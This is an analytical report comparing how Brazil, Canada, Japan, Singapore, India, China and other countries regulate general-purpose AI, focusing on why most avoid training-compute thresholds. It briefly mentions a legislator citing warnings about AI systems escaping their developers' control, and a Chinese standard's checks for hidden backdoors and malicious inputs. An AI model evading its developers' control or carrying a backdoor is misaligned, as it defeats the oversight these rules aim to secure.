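In an English translation of the bill from Brazil's National Congress, Article 4 of the Senate text defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on a model "trained with large-scale databases" and can perform a wide variety of tasks, including some for which nobody specifically trained it. The bill doesn't specify how large "large-scale" is, and the phrase describes the data, which is only one factor in training compute. A model with a billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would use a great deal of data but only about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

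The same article defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system "with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". The EU's definition also mentions fundamental rights, but it ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Brazil's does not, so a model with fairly modest capabilities could qualify if enough people relied on it.

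It is also unclear whether a system must be both general-purpose and generative to meet the definition. *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023* (Batista, 2025), a presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, quotes the Portuguese wording, which joins the two terms with "and" (*e*). *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024), an analysis for the research group Data Privacy Brasil, uses "or" in its summary. If both are required, a system that only generates images would fall outside the definition.

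### Who decides that a system carries it

Article 29 of the bill requires developers of general-purpose and generative systems to make a preliminary assessment of the risks they expect, including any systemic risk. For other systems this assessment is optional. The developer must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the system and apply the bill's criteria for high-risk AI. These criteria include how far the damage could be reversed, whether the system affects vulnerable groups and how hard it is to audit, but none concerns the resources used in training.

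Under Article 12, the competent authority may reclassify a system after notifying the company and hearing its defence, and may order a fuller assessment of its impact on fundamental rights. The power probably extends to systemic risk, although the article doesn't mention it, because developers identify systemic risk through the same preliminary assessment. The competent authority would be the ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, which would coordinate a network of sector regulators called the SIA.

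Without a presumption like the EU's, a developer in Brazil that found no systemic risk would have no extra duties unless the authority overruled it. That would give developers a reason to find none, and the authority would have no compute figure to help it choose which assessments to check. Sector regulators could at least ask to see the assessments.

The invented systems in this table show how far the two approaches can differ.

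| System | EU | Brazil's Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, sold to a few laboratories | Presumed to carry systemic risk | Depends on the developer's assessment, and could well fall outside |
| General-purpose chatbot trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, used by half the country | Not presumed to, though the Commission can designate it | Likely to qualify if it could seriously affect people's rights |
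| Hiring tool trained with 10^20 FLOP | No systemic risk, but a high-risk use | No systemic risk, but a high-risk use |

### What follows from the finding

Before releasing a system with systemic risk commercially, its developer would have to meet seven requirements in Article 30:

- describe the model
- document the tests and analyses used to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks
- document the risks that remain and cannot be mitigated
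- use only data sets that were lawfully collected and are properly governed
- publish a summary of the training data
- design the system to use less energy and fewer resources
- prepare technical documentation and instructions that other developers, distributors and users can understand.

These duties also apply to open-source models. Under Article 32, a developer that lets other companies build on its system, for instance through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), must also cooperate with them to reduce risks for as long as it supports the service.

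Article 30 of Brazil's bill sets lighter requirements than the EU does for models with systemic risk. The EU asks developers of general-purpose models generally for a training-data summary, including for models well below 10^25 FLOP, but requires adversarial testing and protection against theft only for models with systemic risk. Article 30 doesn't explicitly require either of those two measures. Brazil's bill does require reports of serious incidents, but from AI companies in general, and only once a sector regulator has set the deadline and the criteria for seriousness.

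Article 1 also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. A law whose duties begin at commercial release has less need for a test that works during training, because the developer can test the finished system by the time those duties apply.

### Did an earlier version contain a number?

The definitions in three successive versions of the bill contain no FLOP figure. An intermediate draft could have included one outside the definitions, but there is no sign of it.

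The original bill, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), required every provider to assess its system before release, and providers of general-purpose systems had to include the purposes they intended. It banned some uses, such as social scoring by the state, and listed others as high-risk, such as medical diagnosis and recruitment. It used the phrase "systemic risks" only in a general principle about preventing harm from AI of any kind. Its criteria for adding new high-risk systems included scale, meaning the number of people affected, the geographical extent, and how long and how often the system was used.

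Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur (the member responsible for drafting a committee's version of a bill), added rules for general-purpose AI in mid-2024, explaining in his report that they were meant to bring the bill closer to the "international context". This is the closest the Brazilian record comes to an official statement that the Senate was following foreign models, although the phrase doesn't name the EU. His draft did not yet define systemic risk, but the text the committee approved on 5 December 2024 did. By then the EU had long since settled on its own systemic-risk category and compute threshold, so the Senate's drafters could have taken both, but they took only the category.

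### Still in the Chamber of Deputies

The bill is not law. The Chamber received it in March 2025 and gave it to a special committee, which held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, at first planned to keep the Senate's risk grading and hold a vote by the end of the year, Tele.Síntese's *Relator do PL da IA quer incorporar o ReData e votar texto* (2025) reported in August.

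By late May 2026 he had changed his mind about the risk classification and told reporters he would take it out of the bill and leave it to regulators, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. If he does, Brazil could end up with less of the EU's structure than the Senate voted for. His remarks were about high-risk systems, and it is unconfirmed whether he would also remove the systemic risk category.

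Congress then delayed the vote repeatedly. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had expected the committee to receive Ribeiro's report on 9 June. That day he said the report was unfinished and still needed discussion with the Senate, according to TNOnline's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. In July Congress postponed the vote until after the elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 related proposals to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

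A São Paulo court gave the bill new urgency on 3 November when it barred Meta from using news content without permission. Members of both houses said they wanted to vote before the end of the year, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Proibição da Meta de usar material jornalístico impulsiona debate sobre remunenação*. The Chamber's record on 5 November still showed the bill waiting for Ribeiro's opinion, with no date for a vote, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), although the Folha article describes it as ready for the full Chamber. Any change the Chamber makes will send the bill back to the Senate. Most of the bill would take effect 730 days after publication, so if it were published as law on the last day of 2026, most of it would not apply until the end of 2028.

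In December 2025, the executive sent Congress a companion bill that would create the SIA. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider the two bills together. The government probably needed a separate bill because under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose new federal agencies, and the Senate text merely authorizes the executive to set up the system. It is unconfirmed whether the companion bill mentions compute, though that would be unusual in a bill about which agencies do what.

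### Canada's high-impact systems

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. It placed its main duties on "high-impact" systems but left the criteria for them to later regulations. A government paper of March 2023 suggested factors such as how severe the harm could be, how widely people used the system and whether they could opt out. These factors would all have measured the effects of using a system, and none of them was training compute.

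In November 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a parliamentary committee a set of amendments. They named seven classes of high-impact use:

- decisions about employment
- decisions about access to services
- the processing of biometric data
- the moderation and ranking of online content
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and tribunals
- policing.

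The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems, defined roughly as systems designed to be used or adapted for many purposes in many fields. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess the harm it might do, take steps to reduce that harm and test whether those steps worked. If the system produced text, images or sound, the developer would also have had to try to make its output recognizable as AI-generated.

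This definition was based on how broadly a model could be used, not how powerful it was. A start-up that trained a general-purpose model with 10^22 FLOP would have had the same kind of duties as a developer that used ten thousand times as much compute. Canada would therefore have regulated more general-purpose models than a compute threshold does, without treating the largest differently.

The bill died for unrelated reasons when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, the day Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. Prorogation ends the session and every unfinished government bill. The bill was still in committee, and the committee had not adopted the AI amendments.

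The next government appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. The government had introduced no replacement for AIDA by the end of 2025. A voluntary code for advanced generative AI, published in September 2023, did not depend on AIDA and has no compute threshold. It is unconfirmed whether any Canadian proposal made in 2026 has one.

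### Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Chile

Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It sorts systems into high, medium and low risk, mainly by the harm they could cause.

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It too grades systems by risk and bans some practices.

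Taiwan's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2025. The act mostly sets out principles for the government to follow, and it leaves the framework for classifying risk to the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

Chile's government introduced its bill in May 2024. The bill has categories ranging from unacceptable risk to no evident risk, and it looks more like the EU's tiered system than the other three texts do.

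The absence of a compute criterion is less certain for all four than for Brazil. Earlier drafts may have contained one that legislators later removed, and in Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan an agency could still add one through detailed rules.

### Which parts each country took

| Country | Risk tiers | "Systemic risk" category | Compute number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (bill) | Yes, though the Chamber's rapporteur wants to remove them | Yes, defined by effects on rights | None in the definition or the list of duties |
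| Canada (lapsed bill) | One regulated class, "high-impact" | No | None |
| Vietnam | Yes | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Taiwan | Left to a ministry | Unconfirmed | None known |
| Chile (bill) | Yes | Unconfirmed | None known |

South Korea did the opposite of Brazil, adopting a number (ten times the EU's) without the presumption.

A resemblance doesn't prove that a country copied the EU, because grading rules by risk is an old idea that regulators of medicines and machinery also use. Brazil and Canada both said they wanted to follow international practice. The Canadian government's March 2023 paper named the EU AI Act, but also the OECD's AI principles and a US risk-management framework. Brazil's systemic risk category is stronger evidence of copying, because the phrase is unusual for general-purpose AI and entered Brazil's definitions only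 after the EU had adopted it.

### Why leave the number out?

Timing may explain part of Canada's choice. Champagne's amendments reached the committee less than two weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including the 10^25 figure, in December 2023. The American figure of 10^26 was available by then and a month old, but it triggered a duty to report to the government, which AIDA was not designed to impose. Brazil's original bill was earlier still, but its final Senate text came a year after the EU agreement, so timing cannot explain that version.

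One possible but not very convincing inference is that governments saw no use for a threshold that no domestic developer was close to reaching. South Korea adopted 10^26 although its government believed no model anywhere qualified. A threshold that only foreign companies exceed places no burden on domestic industry, which should make it easier to adopt. The explanation is stronger if the law can't reach those foreign companies, and The Rio Times considers it unsettled whether Brazil's bill would reach American developers. The explanation fits Canada poorly because Cohere, a developer of large language models, is based in Toronto. Brazilian legislators have also shown concern about frontier AI. In November 2026 Ribeiro cited warnings from the leaders of large AI companies about losing control of their systems, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma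 Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026).

The focus on rights and uses has better support. Brazil's bill began with a committee of jurists, and Zanatta and Rielli's account says the main disputes that shaped it in 2024 were over workers' protections, copyright, the integrity of information, and how far to regulate by risk. A legislature debating facial recognition and payments to musicians has little reason to consider how much compute was used to train a model. IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, stated the principle most strongly in its opinion on the July 2024 text. It argued that no regulation should rest on technological standards, because they quickly become obsolete, and that the law should regulate how people use the technology.

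That argument would rule out a compute threshold, but it would also rule out much of what the Senate passed. "General-purpose and generative" describes a kind of technology, and a law based only on uses would have no systemic risk category. The EU's Act is also largely about rights and uses, yet it includes a compute threshold. The focus on rights and uses therefore better explains why nobody in Brazil pressed for a threshold than why the drafters adopted the EU's category without one.

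Brazilian legislators themselves have given only one of these reasons, delegation to a regulator, and they were defending flexible lists of risky uses, not the lack of a compute figure. When a senator proposed taking away the authority's power to change those lists, Gomes rejected the amendment because new applications appear faster than Congress can legislate. In 2026, Ribeiro similarly told reporters that a technology may be high-risk when it first appears and stop being so once people have tested and controlled it. A compute threshold can't reflect that change, because a model's training compute doesn't fall when its developer makes it safer.

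The EU wrote an initial threshold of 10^25 FLOP into the AI Act and let the Commission amend it. Brazil's Senate set no initial figure, but its regulator, the ANPD, could adopt one under Article 33, which lets it simplify or waive the duties for general-purpose AI according to the risk involved and the state of technology. For example, the ANPD could exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A model above that threshold would still need a finding of systemic risk before Article 30 applied, so the result would be closer to South Korea's cumulative conditions than to the EU's presumption.

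## Why did Japan, Singapore and India decline compute triggers?

None of the three countries has a compute threshold, and none is known to have rejected the idea in an official document. Japan came closest to adopting one. In 2024 its ruling party and then its government considered special duties for developers of large models, but a government panel moved away from the plan within a year, partly because some high-performing models no longer depended on scale. Singapore chose voluntary frameworks and testing tools, and India chose guidelines and existing law. Why those two have no threshold can only be inferred from what officials said about AI laws in general.

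### Japan's draft of February 2024

The first detailed plan came from four lawyers and a professor writing for a working group of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues, 2024) outlined a "basic act on promoting responsible AI". The government would designate certain developers of foundation models (large models that other companies adapt for many uses) based on the "scale" and "purpose" of their models.

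The draft left open how to measure either one. Its examples were the number of parameters, the training data and whether the model was general-purpose. It gave no FLOP figure. But parameters and training data largely determine a language model's training compute, so a designation based on both would have worked much like a compute threshold.

Designated developers would have had seven duties, which the authors adapted from the voluntary commitments that American AI companies made to the White House in 2023:

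- test models in especially high-risk areas, using their own staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in security for unreleased model weights
- help third parties find and report vulnerabilities
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- support research on risks to society.

Industry would have written the detailed standards. Developers would have reported regularly to the government or to a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute, and the government could have inspected their premises after an incident or a breach. The draft proposed fines and criminal penalties but left the amounts for later.

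The paper's case for a law rested on foreign developers, so it didn't depend on Japan having a developer near the frontier. In one scenario, a company from a country outside the G7's Hiroshima process offers a powerful model in Japan, and the Japanese government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, an American model causes trouble, and its developer gives full details to regulators in the US and Europe, who can demand them, while Japan gets only what the company chooses to share.

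### How the plan lost its target

At first the government seemed to be following the party. On 1 May 2024, *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says* (Allan, 2024) relayed a Nikkei report that a bill planned for 2025 would cover large domestic and foreign developers and might include fines. Three weeks later, the government's AI Strategy Council decided to start studying legal regulation that summer, mainly for developers of high-risk generative AI (Jiji Press, 2024).

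In *「AI制度に関する考え方」について*, the paper before the council that month, the government's AI Strategy Team (2024) gave the American and European compute figures in footnotes and noted that both governments put duties on developers of large general-purpose models. But it warned that a model's size might not track its performance in future, which would make it hard to define a level of risk numerically. It suggested weighing size and use together rather than relying on size alone.

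Prime Minister Fumio Kishida opened the first meeting of a new study group in August and asked for rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology, Jiji Press reported. Over the next month the group heard from 15 researchers, companies and other organizations, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Japanese developer Preferred Networks. Shigeru Ishiba had replaced Kishida by the time the group finished its draft in December. The draft said legal regulation should be limited to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily, and Ishiba asked for a bill on that basis, Jiji reported on 26 December.

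The final version, the AI Strategy Council and AI Policy Study Group's *中間とりまとめ* (2025), contains the closest thing to an official Japanese position on compute thresholds. It notes that other countries regulate AI by scale, such as training compute, or by number of users. It says Japan needs to study which factors to consider, because high-performing AI that does not depend on scale has since appeared.

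| Date | Text | Who would have duties | How the government would identify them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | LDP working group's draft | Designated foundation-model developers | Scale and purpose, with the measures undecided |
| May 2024 | AI Strategy Team's paper | Possibly developers of high-impact, high-risk models | Size and use of the model, considered together |
| February 2025 | Panel's interim report | Companies generally, mostly on a voluntary basis | "Needs study" |
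| June 2025 | AI Promotion Act | Any business that uses or develops AI | No threshold |

*New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, Hiroki Habuka's analysis for the US think tank CSIS, says the interim report "rejected" regulating only large foundation models. The report's own wording is weaker and leaves the choice of criteria open. But the panel proposed no special duties for large models, so the practical result was much the same.

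### Why Japan changed course

The panel preferred light regulation in general, partly because rules with penalties must define exactly whom they cover, which takes time, and are then hard to adjust. It also thought Japanese companies were so careful about compliance that a new rule might make them hesitate to develop products the rule allowed. It said guidelines can change faster and harm innovation less, but conceded that they depend on companies' willingness to follow them.

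CSIS adds three reasons that the panel did not give: nobody could yet assess the safety of advanced models well, the US was easing its rules under President Trump, and the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious legislation difficult.

Trump rescinded the Biden order almost four weeks after the panel had settled on its main approach, so the rescission could not have influenced that choice, though his election in November 2024 could have. DeepSeek's January release, which drew attention to how well a cheaply trained model could perform, also came too late to explain the December text, and CSIS says it changed little in the final version.

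The lost majority is a more plausible explanation for the lack of fines than for the lack of a threshold. A divided parliament might well refuse to give the government powers to inspect and punish, but it could have accepted a compute threshold that triggered only a duty to report. It is also implausible that the study group and its parent council left out the main idea of the party's draft because they didn't know about it. Three of the five people who wrote the draft were members of these bodies, Tonomura and Ikegai of the study group and Okada of the council.

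### What the AI Promotion Act does

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, and it took full effect that September. Its English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), defines AI as technology that artificially substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, and sets no minimum size for that technology.

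Article 7 requires businesses that develop AI products, or use AI in their work, to cooperate with the government's measures. A shop that uses a customer-service chatbot therefore has the same legal duty to cooperate as the company that trained the underlying model. Under Article 13, the government writes guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it studies how people develop and use AI, analyses cases where misuse has harmed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice based on what it finds.

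The Act contains no fines. The panel had argued that stating a duty in law influences companies even without penalties. This may well be true of Japanese companies if they are as careful as the panel believed, but less obviously so of a foreign developer with staff and servers abroad. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, says the text does not mention foreign companies, though discussion in parliament indicated that it should apply to them.

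Article 16 also allows "other necessary measures", without specifying them. While the bill was being prepared, Ishiba told parliament that the government would begin with guidance and take stronger measures if guidance wasn't enough. The Act gives no express power to stop a release or order a company to hand over test results, so a stronger measure of that kind would probably need another law. NBR's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* objects to calling the result "hands-off". The objection is partly reasonable, because the government now has a legal duty to investigate, but it has no way to compel anyone to answer.

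The Act treats computing capacity as something the government should supply. Under Article 12, the government must expand shared facilities for large-scale information processing and open them to researchers and businesses. The reason appears in the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill. Private investment in Japanese AI was about $700 million in 2023, roughly a hundredth of the American figure, and only 9 percent of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46 percent in the US.

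Article 18 of the Act requires a basic plan for AI policy. A government draft of the plan has four strands: faster adoption, stronger development, leadership in AI governance and continuing social change. The Act also requires the government to review the law in light of international trends, but sets no date. A later government could therefore reconsider thresholds, but would not have to.

The LDP has since focused on testing. In December 2025 its AI subcommittee published an urgent proposal on Japan's AI Safety Institute. It wanted developers worldwide to commission the institute to evaluate frontier models before release. The institute would work through agreements with developers, as Britain's does, and the proposal uses the British institute as its benchmark. The party had once proposed inspections and fines, but its next white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), has a section headed "From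 strong or weak regulation to the design of trust" and no longer presents the strictness of regulation as the main issue.

### Singapore's frameworks

Singapore has no general AI law. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, published in May 2024 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, is voluntary. It covers nine areas, including accountability, data, third-party testing, incident reporting and labels showing where content came from. It suggests that developers publish something like a food label for each model, describing its training data, test results, known risks and intended uses.

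The framework allows for a threshold. It says governments will need more information about models that could pose high risks, such as advanced models with national security implications, and that policymakers could define levels of risk above which extra oversight applies. But Singapore has not set such a level, and the framework does not say that compute should measure it.

A second framework, from January 2026, covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. It asks organizations to limit in advance what an agent can do, keep people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. For example, an organization might let an agent read a customer database but require a person to approve any change.

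Training compute would be a poor test of when these precautions are needed, because a model is much more dangerous with a company's passwords than without them, even though its training compute is the same. But the framework is mainly for organizations that deploy agents, and a government could not use it to learn that someone was training an unusually powerful model.

AI Verify, a set of testing tools that Singapore first offered in 2022, helps companies check their systems against principles such as fairness, robustness and transparency. A companion toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests large language models. The tools work on models of any size, so they need no compute threshold, and developers can choose not to use them.

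In June 2023 Lee Wan Sie, a senior IMDA official, told CNBC that Singapore was not then looking at regulating AI and wanted to learn from the industry first. Her statement did not mention compute. Parliament has since legislated on narrow problems. In October 2024, for instance, it banned, during elections, manipulated content that realistically shows candidates saying or doing things they did not. No minister is known to have given a reason for or against a compute threshold.

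### India's permission rule, and its two weeks

India briefly had the strictest rule of the three, at least on paper. In an advisory on 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users, and to label the models as possibly unreliable. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done. A few days earlier, ministers had criticized Google's Gemini for its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

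The advisory did not define how much testing was enough, and it set no size threshold. A three-person start-up with a small translation model could have needed permission just as Google did. After start-ups and investors protested, the junior minister responsible, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the rule was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, but the text contained no such exemption. Lawyers also questioned whether an advisory could create such a duty.

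On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the report but kept the labels. On 7 March, between the two versions, the cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth more than 100 billion rupees. Much of the money was for computing capacity, including subsidized chips for the start-ups that the government had been asking to apply for permission.

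This episode shows the risk of regulating without saying whom the rule covers at least as much as it shows the risk of regulating AI, which is the lesson often drawn from it. Chandrasekhar's clarification tried to add a size limit afterwards, but a compute threshold or a developer-size test in the original text would have exempted the start-ups from the beginning. Even then, "under-tested" would have had no definition, and the government would have had no published process for granting permission.

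The ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 took a much lighter approach. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and they conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can deal with many of the risks. For example, if someone uses a model to impersonate a bank, fraud law applies whatever the model's size.

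The guidelines do acknowledge gaps. They recommend that the government review, among other things, how the Information Technology Act's rules for "intermediaries", which were written for companies that carry other people's content, apply to AI developers whose systems generate content. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, a group to coordinate policy across ministries and a risk assessment based on evidence of harm in India. A compute threshold fits awkwardly with such an assessment, because it is meant to identify models before there is any evidence of harm.

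In February 2026 India made one part of its approach binding. Amended rules under the same Act require platforms to label AI-generated audio and images that seem authentic, and shorten the deadline for removing unlawful content after an official order to three hours. These duties depend on what a system produces and where that content appears, so they cover deepfakes made with small open models. This is sensible because most deepfakes require only a small model.

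### Do the reasons hold up?

Officials in Japan and India have both relied on existing law, though Japan never claimed it was enough. The Cabinet Office's summary of the 2025 bill says the country needs a new law alongside existing ones, and cites a survey in which only 13 percent of Japanese respondents thought current rules made AI safe to use. The panel's interim report includes a table of AI risks and the laws that address them. It lists several laws each for fraud, defamation, faulty self-driving cars and computer viruses, but none for the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence.

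Frontier AI laws elsewhere are meant to address that risk, among others. The argument from existing law is therefore weakest where a compute threshold would be most useful, though it is strong for nearly everything else in the table. Existing law also applies mostly after someone has been hurt, whereas the LDP draft was meant to inform the government about powerful models beforehand.

The argument that a numerical threshold quickly goes out of date has better support, and it is the only one of the four that a Japanese official document applies directly to training compute. But even if a threshold misses efficient models, the models above it may still need scrutiny. The May 2024 paper suggested considering size along with use, which would have dealt with part of the problem. To make the figure easier to update, Japan could also have put it in a decree, as South Korea did.

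Deterring investment is a serious concern for countries that want to catch up, but the risk depends on how high the threshold is. Preferred Networks' group trained PLaMo-100B, one of the larger Japanese language models of 2024. The model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on two trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule at 10^26 FLOP would not have affected the group, which could have used 80 times as much compute before reaching that threshold and eight times as much before reaching the EU's.

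Such a rule could still affect local companies indirectly. Many build their products on foreign models, and a developer that disliked the duties might delay or skip a release in Japan or India. Singapore has the most reason to worry about this because its market is small. Japan and India have more bargaining power, and a developer would have little reason to leave over a modest duty to report or to share test results it already produces for other governments. The risk would be greater with a rule that required permission, like India's first advisory.

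No official in the three countries is known to have argued that a threshold is pointless because few domestic models are near it. Japan's documents suggest a different view, though the size of local developers might suggest this one. The interim report says foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan and that any rules should apply to them too, partly because exempting them would put Japanese companies at a disadvantage. A high threshold would have exempted Japanese companies, the effect CCIA complained of in South Korea.

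Enforcement is the harder problem. The AI Strategy Team warned in May 2024 that it might be difficult to make developers comply across borders, and raised the possibility of acting against the supply or use of a non-compliant developer's AI within Japan. A government has some reason to prefer cooperation if it doubts it can enforce a rule against the only companies the rule covers. This may best explain why Japan has no compute threshold, but it is an inference, because the panel recommended covering foreign companies and did not cite enforcement as a reason to leave out a threshold.

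The AI agent incidents of mid-2026 tested that preference because they involved the foreign developers whose cooperation all three countries depend on. Australia responded to its own incident with plans for mandatory duties. It is unconfirmed whether Japan, Singapore or India has since moved toward such duties, and none is known to have proposed a compute threshold.

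## Why does China file AI services instead of counting training compute?

China regulates generative AI mainly as a public information service, so its rules depend on who can use a product rather than how much compute was used to train it. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), keeps a register of these services and expects even small public chatbots to be on it. The best-documented reason for this approach is that the rules grew out of controls on online content. No known official statement explains why they leave out training compute. In 2024 a group of Chinese scholars proposed compute as one criterion for stricter duties, but did not specify a threshold.

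The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The CAC and six other regulators issued them on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023). They took effect that August and are still in force.

### A chatbot's route to the register

Suppose a company has trained a language model with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot. By the usual formula, the training took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one eight-thousandth of the EU's threshold.

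A company first has to establish whether the Interim Measures apply. Article 2, which the law firm Han Kun (2023) quotes, covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content "to the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China". The measures therefore cover a public chatbot but would generally not cover an assistant that only the company's own staff could use.

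The duty to file depends on a second test, whether the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from 2018 rules on security assessments for internet services, which list forums, blogs, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could mobilize people to act. A private conversation with a chatbot fits the list poorly, because nobody else sees what the user writes. But the test has no minimum number of users, and relying on a narrow reading would be risky for a company. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a 2026 guide for businesses, starts with whether a service is open to the public and then covers how it uses a model.

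The company next assesses the safety of its training data and the chatbot's answers against a national standard. It applies through its local cyberspace office, and the CAC completes the filing at national level. According to Mondaq's guide, applicants usually have to explain where the model came from, what data it was trained on, what the service can do, and how they control content and other risks.

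Filing in China looks more like an approval process than the name suggests, because it involves a review of about two months before launch. Mondaq's guide describes filing as a step before normal operation, and the average time in Beijing had fallen to two months by February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The CAC then adds the chatbot to its public register. The company must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

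### What the safety assessment tests

The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" in its number means it is recommended, not mandatory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, registration and testing, so a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to complete a filing.

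It lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that conflicts with "socialist core values", such as pornography and incitement to subvert the state. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information.

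| What the provider checks | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand and by software | At least 1,000 questions for each method | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
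| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 5 percent limit for data sources and the 90 percent pass rate for answers are in the standard's main requirements. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. That appendix also calls for the provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, and a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly.

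If the company checks 1,000 answers by hand, the chatbot can pass with up to 100 that contain a listed risk. The last test in the table prevents a cautious provider from making its chatbot refuse every political question. The chatbot may refuse at most 15 of a sample of 300 questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

These pass marks don't vary with training compute, so the company's small chatbot faces the same marks as a service built on one of China's largest models. However, the number of people monitoring a service's output must suit the service's scale.

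The assessment is mostly about content. None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with building a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, although "endangering national security" is broad enough to include the first. The standard does require defences against malicious inputs, checks for hidden backdoors in the model and a new safety assessment after important updates. In the introduction to its translation, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek all helped to draft the standard, so the largest providers are less likely to find it unworkable.

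### Three procedures with similar names

A provider can have to complete more than one of three procedures.

| Procedure | When it applies | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | A service able to shape public opinion uses a recommendation or content-generating algorithm | Rules in force since March 2022 and January 2023 |
| Generative AI filing | A company offers the public its own model, an unfiled open-source model or a substantially altered one | 2023 Interim Measures; the CAC completes the filing |
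| Registration | A public app or function directly calls a model that someone has already filed | CAC notices; the local cyberspace office handles it |

Algorithm filing is China's oldest filing requirement for AI services. The 2022 rules cover news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and similar systems. The 2023 rules cover "deep synthesis", meaning generated text, voices, images and virtual people. Under the 2023 rules, both the company that offers the service and the company that supplies the technology must file, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

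Registration is for companies that build on other people's models. A travel app that sends its users' questions to a filed chatbot model would register locally instead of repeating the full filing. This partly addresses CCIA's concern in South Korea that a model's developer would have to repeat the same assessment for every product. In China the most detailed review happens once, and the local office mainly needs to know who runs the app, which model it uses and how the company will keep it safe.

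A company that uses a filed model may still have to complete a procedure itself, though some companies assume otherwise. Mondaq's guide describes a company that added a question-answering feature through a filed model's API and skipped both procedures. Local inspectors told it to complete the appropriate one and correct the breach.

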